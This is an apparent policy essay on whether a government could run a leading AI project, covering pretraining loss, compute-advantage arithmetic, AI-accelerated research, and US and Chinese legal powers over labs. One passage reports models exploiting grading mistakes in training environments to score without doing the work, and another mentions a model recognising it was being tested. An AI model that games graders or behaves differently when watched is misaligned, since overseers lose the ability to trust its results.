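The formula doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that loss is still the best single guide to a model's abilities. He gave losses measured on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively step by step. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki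 expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December to Pachocki's proposal to use loss to set limits on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for such limits. His main objection was that loss describes a model after pretraining, so it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. This matters just as much for a government deciding what to buy.

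To show this, Kaplan compared loss with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmarks into one number. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which puts the capabilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. A Chinese account of Kaplan's post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of very strong internal models"), gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

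| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but is weaker than both o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own measure, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, noting that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity.

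Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the number. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add other training objectives, and the loss would look worse without harming the finished product. Developers would lose nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Even honest figures are hard to compare, because labs test on different text and split it into different tokens. Microsoft is an exception. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same token system and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A government would need similar help from a lab to compare its own base model.

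Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. If he is right, it would be safer for a state with spare compute to put more of it into pretraining than a lab in a hurry would.

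Pretraining loss still matters. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the progress in between came mostly from post-training. The loss then began to fall fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, found that it had dropped by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas and unused computing power at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

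These figures allow a rough estimate of what five times the compute would do today. The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, but if it is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the Chinchilla exponent still applies, a fivefold increase would lower the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra's base model from 0.761 to between 0.66 and 0.70. OpenAI would achieve the same reduction in four to eight months at the 2026 rate, but would have needed two and a half to four and a half years at the earlier rate.

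### Converting an advantage into months

Most developers improve their models every year with more compute and better methods, so a compute advantage can be expressed as the time the field needs to make the same gain.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year. More recent spending suggests a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, their computing power is growing about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year. A middle value of 4.5 seems reasonable.

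Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the requirement had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated a factor of about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares these two figures with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and warns that their agreement means little because training efficiency differs from the efficiency of running a model. Epoch AI's figure of 2.8, which rounds to 3, is for training.

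With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3, or 13.5-fold, a year. A fivefold compute advantage therefore equals ln 5 / ln 4.5, or 1.07 years, of compute growth, but only ln 5 / ln 13.5, or 0.62 years (just over seven months), of combined progress.

The reverse calculation gives the time rivals need to catch up with a project that has more compute. If a project has five times as much compute as its rivals and both sides expand at the same rate, but the project neither develops nor acquires new methods while its rivals become three times as efficient every year, the rivals catch up after ln 5 / ln 3, or 1.46 years. The table gives illustrative results for other advantages. Merging the five largest American labs gives about 3.5 times the compute of the largest, and also cutting off their customers gives up to seven times the largest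 lab's research compute.

| Compute advantage | Months of compute growth | Months of combined progress | Months until an isolated project loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 times | 13 | 7 | 18 |
| 7 times | 16 | 9 | 21 |
| 10 times | 18 | 11 | 25 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the advantage from five to ten adds only about three months to the lead. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more, and estimates of it vary enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that progress has been very fast, possibly tenfold a year or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the least compute that any model had needed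 to reach each level of capability. That number falls much faster, perhaps because developers who follow can copy what has already worked. For a fivefold advantage, the choice of estimate changes the answer a lot:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Months of combined progress | Months until an isolated project loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of Epoch AI's 2024 range) | 9 | 33 |
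| 3 times | 7 | 18 |
| 10 times | 5 | 8 |
| 60 times | 3 | 5 |

The isolated project in these tables is an extreme case, since a real one would employ researchers. If its own methods improved twofold a year while everyone else's improved threefold, it would fall behind by a factor of 1.5 a year, and a fivefold advantage in computing power would last four years. Even a secret project would learn from published papers, though outsiders might tell it less. A government that buys many chips once and then stops would lose its advantage faster. With methods as good as everyone else's, it would lose a fivefold advantage in 13 months, because private labs would keep buying chips.

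Epoch AI also suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. This would make catching up harder than the tables imply, because a competitor can read about a new method in a paper but has to build or steal a good dataset.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that methods now matter more than the size of a training run. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is under five times GPT-4's training compute and a quarter of Grok 3's, yet the Claude models are much stronger. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments,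 synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

This makes a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the most an American project could physically carry out by 2027, look like an odd use of the money. It would be at least 2,000 times larger than most of those Claude runs. On the original Chinchilla fit, it would cut the reducible loss by about 69%, and at 13.5-fold a year it would be worth almost three years of progress. Those gains are large, but they assume that the formula holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. A project could instead use the same compute for thousands of smaller runs and learn from each.

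### Limits that money does not remove

Large training runs often go wrong in ways that small ones do not, so developers need trial runs, which Berg and Ho suggested may have helped to delay GPT-4.5. With a whole country's chips, a trial at a tenth of the full scale could in theory finish in ten days instead of a hundred. Researchers would still have to notice what had gone wrong, find the cause and try again, and more chips speed up only some of that work. GPT-4.5 also shows the risk of bad timing. OpenAI put a lot of compute into pretraining just as reinforcement learning was becoming the more efficient way to improve a model, and o1 outperformed GPT-4.5 on the AECI.

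The supply of text is another limit. The Chinchilla work implies about 20 tokens for each weight, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a model with about 41 trillion weights and 820 trillion tokens. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was around 300 trillion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. With four passes, the run would need about 205 trillion different tokens, about two thirds of the stock, so there would be enough text if the project could collect most of it.

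According to the formula, extra compute helps less when there is no more text to train on. If GPT-3's developers had had five times the compute but no more text, they could only have made the model bigger, and its reducible loss would have fallen by 8% instead of 22%. GPT-3 was an extreme case because it was already short of text. For Chinchilla, which had a better balance between model size and text, the fall would be 14%. Synthetic text, written by other models, can make up for some of the shortage, and labs now use some of their compute to produce it.

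Chips and buildings also take time. Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold expansion adds about a year of waiting applies to a lab's whole stock of computing power. Labs can keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two beyond that by giving them a bigger share of the stock. Epoch AI thought a national project might shorten the delays, but not enough to prevent a slowdown. A general slowdown would make a head start in chips more valuable. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the capacity of newly sold chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the labs' own growth fell to that rate, a fivefold advantage would be worth almost ten months of combined progress instead of seven.

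Reinforcement learning is also limited by the supply of environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. Anthropic runs thousands of them, and Kaplan warns that a grading mistake in even one can teach a model to score points without doing the work. More compute makes this worse because the model gets more practice at exploiting the mistake. According to 凤凰网, faulty environments contributed to some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents. A government could pay for more environments, but the people who design and check them need to know both the subject and how models exploit grading mistakes.

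### When AI does the research

All these conversions assume that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever the project does. That assumption fails if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because extra chips can then run more AI systems doing research and more of their experiments. Better methods would follow sooner and the next models would be better at research, so a one-off advantage could grow by itself.

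Suppose a project has five times its rivals' research compute and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Its methods would improve 11.7-fold a year instead of threefold. After one year, its total advantage would grow from fivefold to about 19-fold, worth 14 months of combined progress at the old pace. If research speed rises only with the fourth root of compute, the advantage would reach about ninefold, or ten months. These exponents are guesses, chosen to show the range.

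The main evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had access to internal benchmark scores, computing figures and about 15 members of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of it.

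If that pace is right, and a year of earlier progress brought a 13.5-fold gain, Anthropic now makes a 182-fold gain each year. Compute grows only 4.5-fold a year, so better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of about 40. A fivefold compute advantage would equal less than four months of such progress, and an isolated project that developed no new methods would lose it in about five months. So the faster AI research goes, the more a government sets a project back by cutting it off from the best methods, unless the government has taken over the lab producing them.

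In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out what METR's estimate would mean for the next two years. They calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their detailed model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure.

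That model's earlier forecast had been far off. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A forecaster should update after a miss that large, but the miss is also a reason not to put much trust in the model's new dates. Mowshowitz, who is worried about the risks, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

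METR's estimate is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the stronger part of the case. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the public version was "missing too much", and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR also wanted far more concrete evidence.

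In staff surveys, people using Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's progress only doubled. Either the staff overestimate the help they get, or something other than their own work limits the pace of progress. That limit may be compute for experiments, which a state would have plenty of if it pooled the labs' chips. METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and saw none that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but a shortage could still slow research.

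Sceptics doubt that AI progress can become self-sustaining. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very rapid progress but calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger for that to happen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he also argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they consist of tidy tasks with clear answers. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models handle much shorter pieces of real research work than popular forecasts assume. METR likewise cautions that its estimate covers well-specified tasks.

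An earlier METR experiment gave sceptics some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models trying to speed up the training of a small language model, each with up to $10,000 to spend. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%. The two best AI models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the result is little evidence about models in late 2026, but it does show how hard it is to improve something that many people have already worked on.

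A doubling of the pace at Anthropic seems more likely than no speed-up, because the benchmark scores, the staff reports and the labs' own statements are all evidence of a speed-up. The evidence for a runaway process is much weaker. Either way, a state-run project's progress would depend heavily on its starting point. A government that took over a leading lab would get the best AI models for doing research, along with the chips. A government that started from an open-weight model would have weaker AI researchers, and the leading lab might pull further ahead while the government tried to catch up.

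### A fivefold advantage on the capabilities index

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the public ECI, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A fivefold compute advantage is equivalent to just over seven months of progress, or about nine points at that rate. A 3.5-fold advantage is equivalent to about seven points and a tenfold one to about 12. Nine points is a clear lead, almost twice the five points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, but private labs have been gaining that much in well under a year.

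The trend has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of the best score almost doubled in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That supports Kaplan's point that capability depends on more than pretraining compute. A new training method that one side keeps to itself could add more than nine points to that side's score.

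Anthropic's unreleased models already have a similar lead over its public ones. Its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released. AECI points do not convert exactly into points on the public index, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*, but the seven-point gap suggests that unreleased models may be ahead of public ones by most of what a fivefold compute advantage would provide. A government that compared its own secret model with the products on sale could therefore believe it was well ahead of a private lab when it was only level.

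## What a government can compel and what it must hire

To pool the leading labs' chips, methods and researchers, a government has to get them from the companies that own or employ them. American law gives the federal government strong powers over chips and buildings, weaker and mostly untested powers over models, and almost none over people. In 2026, the Trump administration tried several of these powers on Anthropic. It restricted who could use the company's models, first inside the government and then around the world, but it couldn't make Anthropic supply a model on the terms it wanted.

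### American legal powers

| Power | What it reaches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | New chips, power equipment and cloud capacity, ahead of other customers | A supplier can usually refuse to make a new product |
| Allocation orders | Possibly existing chips, data centres and access to models | Presidents have rarely used them since the Korean War, so their limits are unclear |
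| Export controls | Foreign customers' and foreign employees' access to chips and models | They can block a model but not produce one |
| Supply-chain designation | A company's sales to the government and its contractors | The government loses a supplier and gains nothing |
| Equity stake | Company decisions, through votes or a veto | Staff can still leave |
| Nationalisation | Everything a company owns, including its weights | It needs Congress and compensation, and doesn't cover staff |

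Priority and allocation orders both come from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes priority orders as the routine part. The government places an order, and the supplier has to fill it before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, for software as well as hardware. A state-run project could use such orders to get chips, gas turbines or cloud computing time ahead of other customers, though it would still have to pay for them.

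Allocation under the Defense Production Act goes much further, letting the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. He may also make companies accept contracts. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, and during the Covid pandemic it redirected medical supplies. The Act also covers energy, and in January 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used it to make gas companies keep supplying a Californian utility that was close to bankruptcy.

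*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a government could use the Act to take up all the computing power that frontier training requires. Private labs would then be unable to train frontier models, although the government would not own the labs. This may be the nearest thing to consolidation in existing law. The paper adds that whether it could work in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

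The main legal doubt is whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it doesn't make. Under the regulations, a supplier can refuse a priority order for such a product unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies claim a wider power, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks Congress would have had to grant it clearly. The Supreme Court has also become reluctant to find enormous powers in vague statutes.

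The distinction between existing and new products matters more for an AI lab than for a steel mill, because it is hard to say what the lab's product is. If the government demands an existing model without the usual limits on its use, it can argue that it wants the same product on different terms. The lab can answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. Forcing a lab to retrain its model looks much more like demanding a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. A lab that sells access to its models but not copies of the weights could similarly object to handing over the weights.

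The Georgetown research centre CSET points out in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that the Act isn't limited to military equipment, so AI is not exempt. President Biden used its information-gathering powers in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, though that order is no longer in force. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the extension in force during the dispute with Anthropic ran only to September 2026.

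### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it told the company to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

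On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Rita Lin noted in her court order that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

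Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to change its terms.

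Even an untested power can be useful as a threat. Rozenshtein made this point two days before the deadline, when other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But Anthropic didn't change its position, even though it risked losing a $200 million agreement and its place in the defence market.

The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The California case concerned a procurement law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. She gave her final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company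 for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which it wrote after announcing the ban. It had also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say they were "very close".

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage",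 as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not American companies that openly build restrictions into their products.

War on the Rocks is therefore only half right to call the designation unlawful. A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests rarely succeed but thinks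 this one has a better chance than most (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

If the appeals court's ruling stands, the government will have a powerful tool against almost any technology supplier. National Law Review points out that a company that can push software updates, or cut off a customer for not paying, could also count as a supply chain risk. That would include the cloud companies that own most of the chips the labs use. But the designation only removes a supplier, which doesn't help a government that wants the company's chips unless the threat alone makes the company give in.

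The Pentagon's supporters reasonably complain that an army can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former security officials reply that punishing the company could cost the government access to the best AI. So far their warning looks right. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude but then ordered its offices to remove it within 180 days, while other agencies sought access to Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

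The Pentagon was less exposed to Anthropic's control than it claimed. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, but it can withhold the next model. At the pace of recent years, just over seven months without improvement leaves a model as far behind as a fivefold disadvantage in computing power would.

### The order of 12 June

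Export controls worked much faster. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, so the company suspended both models worldwide, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic examined a demonstration, found only minor weaknesses and said other public models had similar ones.

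Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

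The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the export order the first major American use of export controls against AI models instead of hardware. The administration won a say over future releases in less than three weeks, whereas the Pentagon had exchanged drafts with Anthropic for about three months without reaching an agreement. The export order probably succeeded because it threatened more of Anthropic's business. It cut off everyone who used the company's best models, while in the Pentagon dispute Anthropic lost one customer and some contractors.

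A state-run project could use this power to hold back competitors or keep a dangerous model away from foreign users, but the power would be a poor way to build anything. An order that bars foreign nationals from a model also bars the lab's foreign researchers from working on it.

### Buying a stake or the whole company

An equity stake lets the government influence a company without running it. The Trump administration has taken stakes or "golden shares", which carry special rights, in about a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration used its special rights at U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of every large AI company.

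With enough shareholder votes, a government could replace a lab's chief executive and choose what the lab trains next. That would count as a state-run project under the definition used here. A smaller stake would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps a veto, which would let it block decisions but not lead a research programme.

Outright nationalisation would probably need an act of Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. National Law Review mentions reports that Anthropic is worth more than $900 billion, which is over three and a half years of spending at Apollo's peak rate. The government would get weights, code and contracts for that money, but most of the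 chips belong to Amazon, Google and other companies. Google DeepMind would be even harder to nationalise, because Google's AI work is tied into its other businesses.

A government might get a lower price by frightening investors first. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes a thought experiment in which political threats lower a company's value. The company then struggles to raise money for the chips it has promised to buy, and the government rescues it in exchange for seats on the board. By then the best staff have started to leave and customers are looking elsewhere, so the government gets control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier. The weak point is the assumption that threats would lower the company's value. Anthropic's reported value rose after the Pentagon banned it, so investors seem to tolerate a lot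 of political risk.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, thinks some AI companies welcome state involvement. In Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), he says OpenAI and Anthropic want to shift their legal liabilities, including copyright claims, and to secure their finances. Karp is not a neutral judge, because his company sells software to governments, but a lab in financial trouble would have more reason to agree to a merger.

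### Control without ownership

Most of what happened in 2026 fits a theory that people call soft nationalisation. On this theory, the American government won't seize the labs. It will take control of them gradually, one lever at a time, and combine as many levers as its security worries require. The levers include:

- inspections and officials placed inside the labs
- limits on large training runs and on who may use a model
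- security rules and background checks for staff
- control over what researchers may publish
- shares, special taxes and limits on profits.

Supporters argue that ownership would add little to this. A government worried about cyberattacks or Chinese spies can deal with those dangers directly and has no wish to run a chatbot business. Taking over some of the world's largest companies would also start a huge legal and political fight, in a country whose politicians generally prefer private competition.

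The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) lists the measures a government would take, in order. First the government demands information about training runs and tests. Then it requires permission for certain releases and decides who may have access. After that it brings the labs into classified work, directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power. Formal nationalisation comes last, if these measures fail or a crisis changes the politics. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary system in which labs give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but the export order days later showed that the government could also compel labs to comply.

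Critics reply that the theory treats AI as an ordinary industry. If the president became convinced that a lab was about to build a machine much smarter than people, the cost of compensation and shareholders' complaints might not stop him for long. The objection is fair, and the gradual theory allows for it by keeping nationalisation as a later option, but this means that how quickly officials change their minds matters more than current law.

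Soft nationalisation would give a government access, security and a veto, but not a larger model. As long as each lab trains its own models on its own share of the chips, the government doesn't get the fivefold or sevenfold advantage in research computing that merging the labs would bring. Only allocation orders, a voluntary merger or a takeover could produce that advantage.

Thierer opposes both the soft and hard versions. He argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition, that officials who own part of the industry will have to choose the winners themselves, and that companies will then put their effort into pleasing politicians. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, but Kahn decided that it was so close to the airlines that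 the government should abolish it. Thierer also fears political control over the output of AI models, a danger that grows as power becomes more concentrated.

His argument works best against permanent control of a whole industry. Airlines had to satisfy millions of passengers, whereas a state-run project would have one main customer and a measurable technical goal. Apollo and the Manhattan Project succeeded without a market. But AI research lacks a blueprint, and a single project could easily back the wrong method, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. To avoid such mistakes, a merged project would need to keep rival teams, and it would lose some of the savings from merging.

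### China's powers over its companies

The Chinese state has more ways to pressure companies and less need to own them. According to The Cairo Review, it can use Communist Party channels inside companies, security reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and informal instructions from officials. It can also direct computing power through state-owned enterprises. The latest five-year plan includes public purchasing and leasing of computing, model testing, and a national system for monitoring computing capacity and directing it to users.

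A Chinese project could probably pool chips and data sooner than an American one. The Chinese government could order labs to cooperate, or decide which of them get scarce chips, without passing new laws or fighting companies in court. The Cairo Review expects it to take these steps before any formal seizure. The government might go further if a company refused to help with military work, if war broke out over Taiwan, or if American labs passed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with other priorities.

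The Cairo Review's essay argues that Beijing is also limited by its need for skilled people. Chinese labs depend on young engineers, open research, commercial customers and the freedom to try things. A lab that lost its best researchers or spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even with extra chips. Chinese policy documents stress pay, attracting talent and support for private firms, which suggests that officials recognise this. But the essay is mostly a reading of official documents and gives no case in which state pressure slowed a Chinese lab, so the drawbacks of compelling companies are harder to see than the advantages.

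### Why researchers can't be requisitioned

A government can order a company to deliver a chip and check that it works, but it can't check whether a researcher has done their best. American law forbids forced labour outside special cases such as military service, so staff at a nationalised lab could resign, and in California their employers generally can't stop them from joining a competitor.

Much of what researchers at private labs know isn't written down. According to jhallard, no lab has a complete recipe for a frontier model. Researchers choose settings partly by experience, guess whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, and sometimes can't explain why a run went well or badly. A few people in each speciality make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. The government could seize the researchers' code and notes, but another team might struggle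 to use them.

Money alone isn't enough to assemble such a team either. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard wrote in early 2026 that Meta still hadn't caught up with the leaders. Many senior researchers are already rich and choose employers partly for their principles. OpenAI attracted strong researchers as a non-profit that offered little financial reward, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, although their companies compete with Anthropic.

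The damage from coercion might be hard to see, because officials would struggle to tell reluctance from an ordinary technical delay. In jhallard's scenario, nobody goes on strike, but people stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves and take twice as long to finish a model. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, and the managers have to reorganise several teams. He made up these details, but he had worked in such a lab.

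Researchers may have less bargaining power in future. AI already does a growing share of the labs' research, and jhallard expects more of the decisions to move to a small group of executives. A government that can't manage 200 irreplaceable researchers may have an easier time with 15 executives, whom it can replace, sue or negotiate with. If AI replaces most of the human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a government takeover after that would lose much less than one today. It would also come when the labs were furthest ahead of anything the government had built.

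### Pay, clearances and procurement

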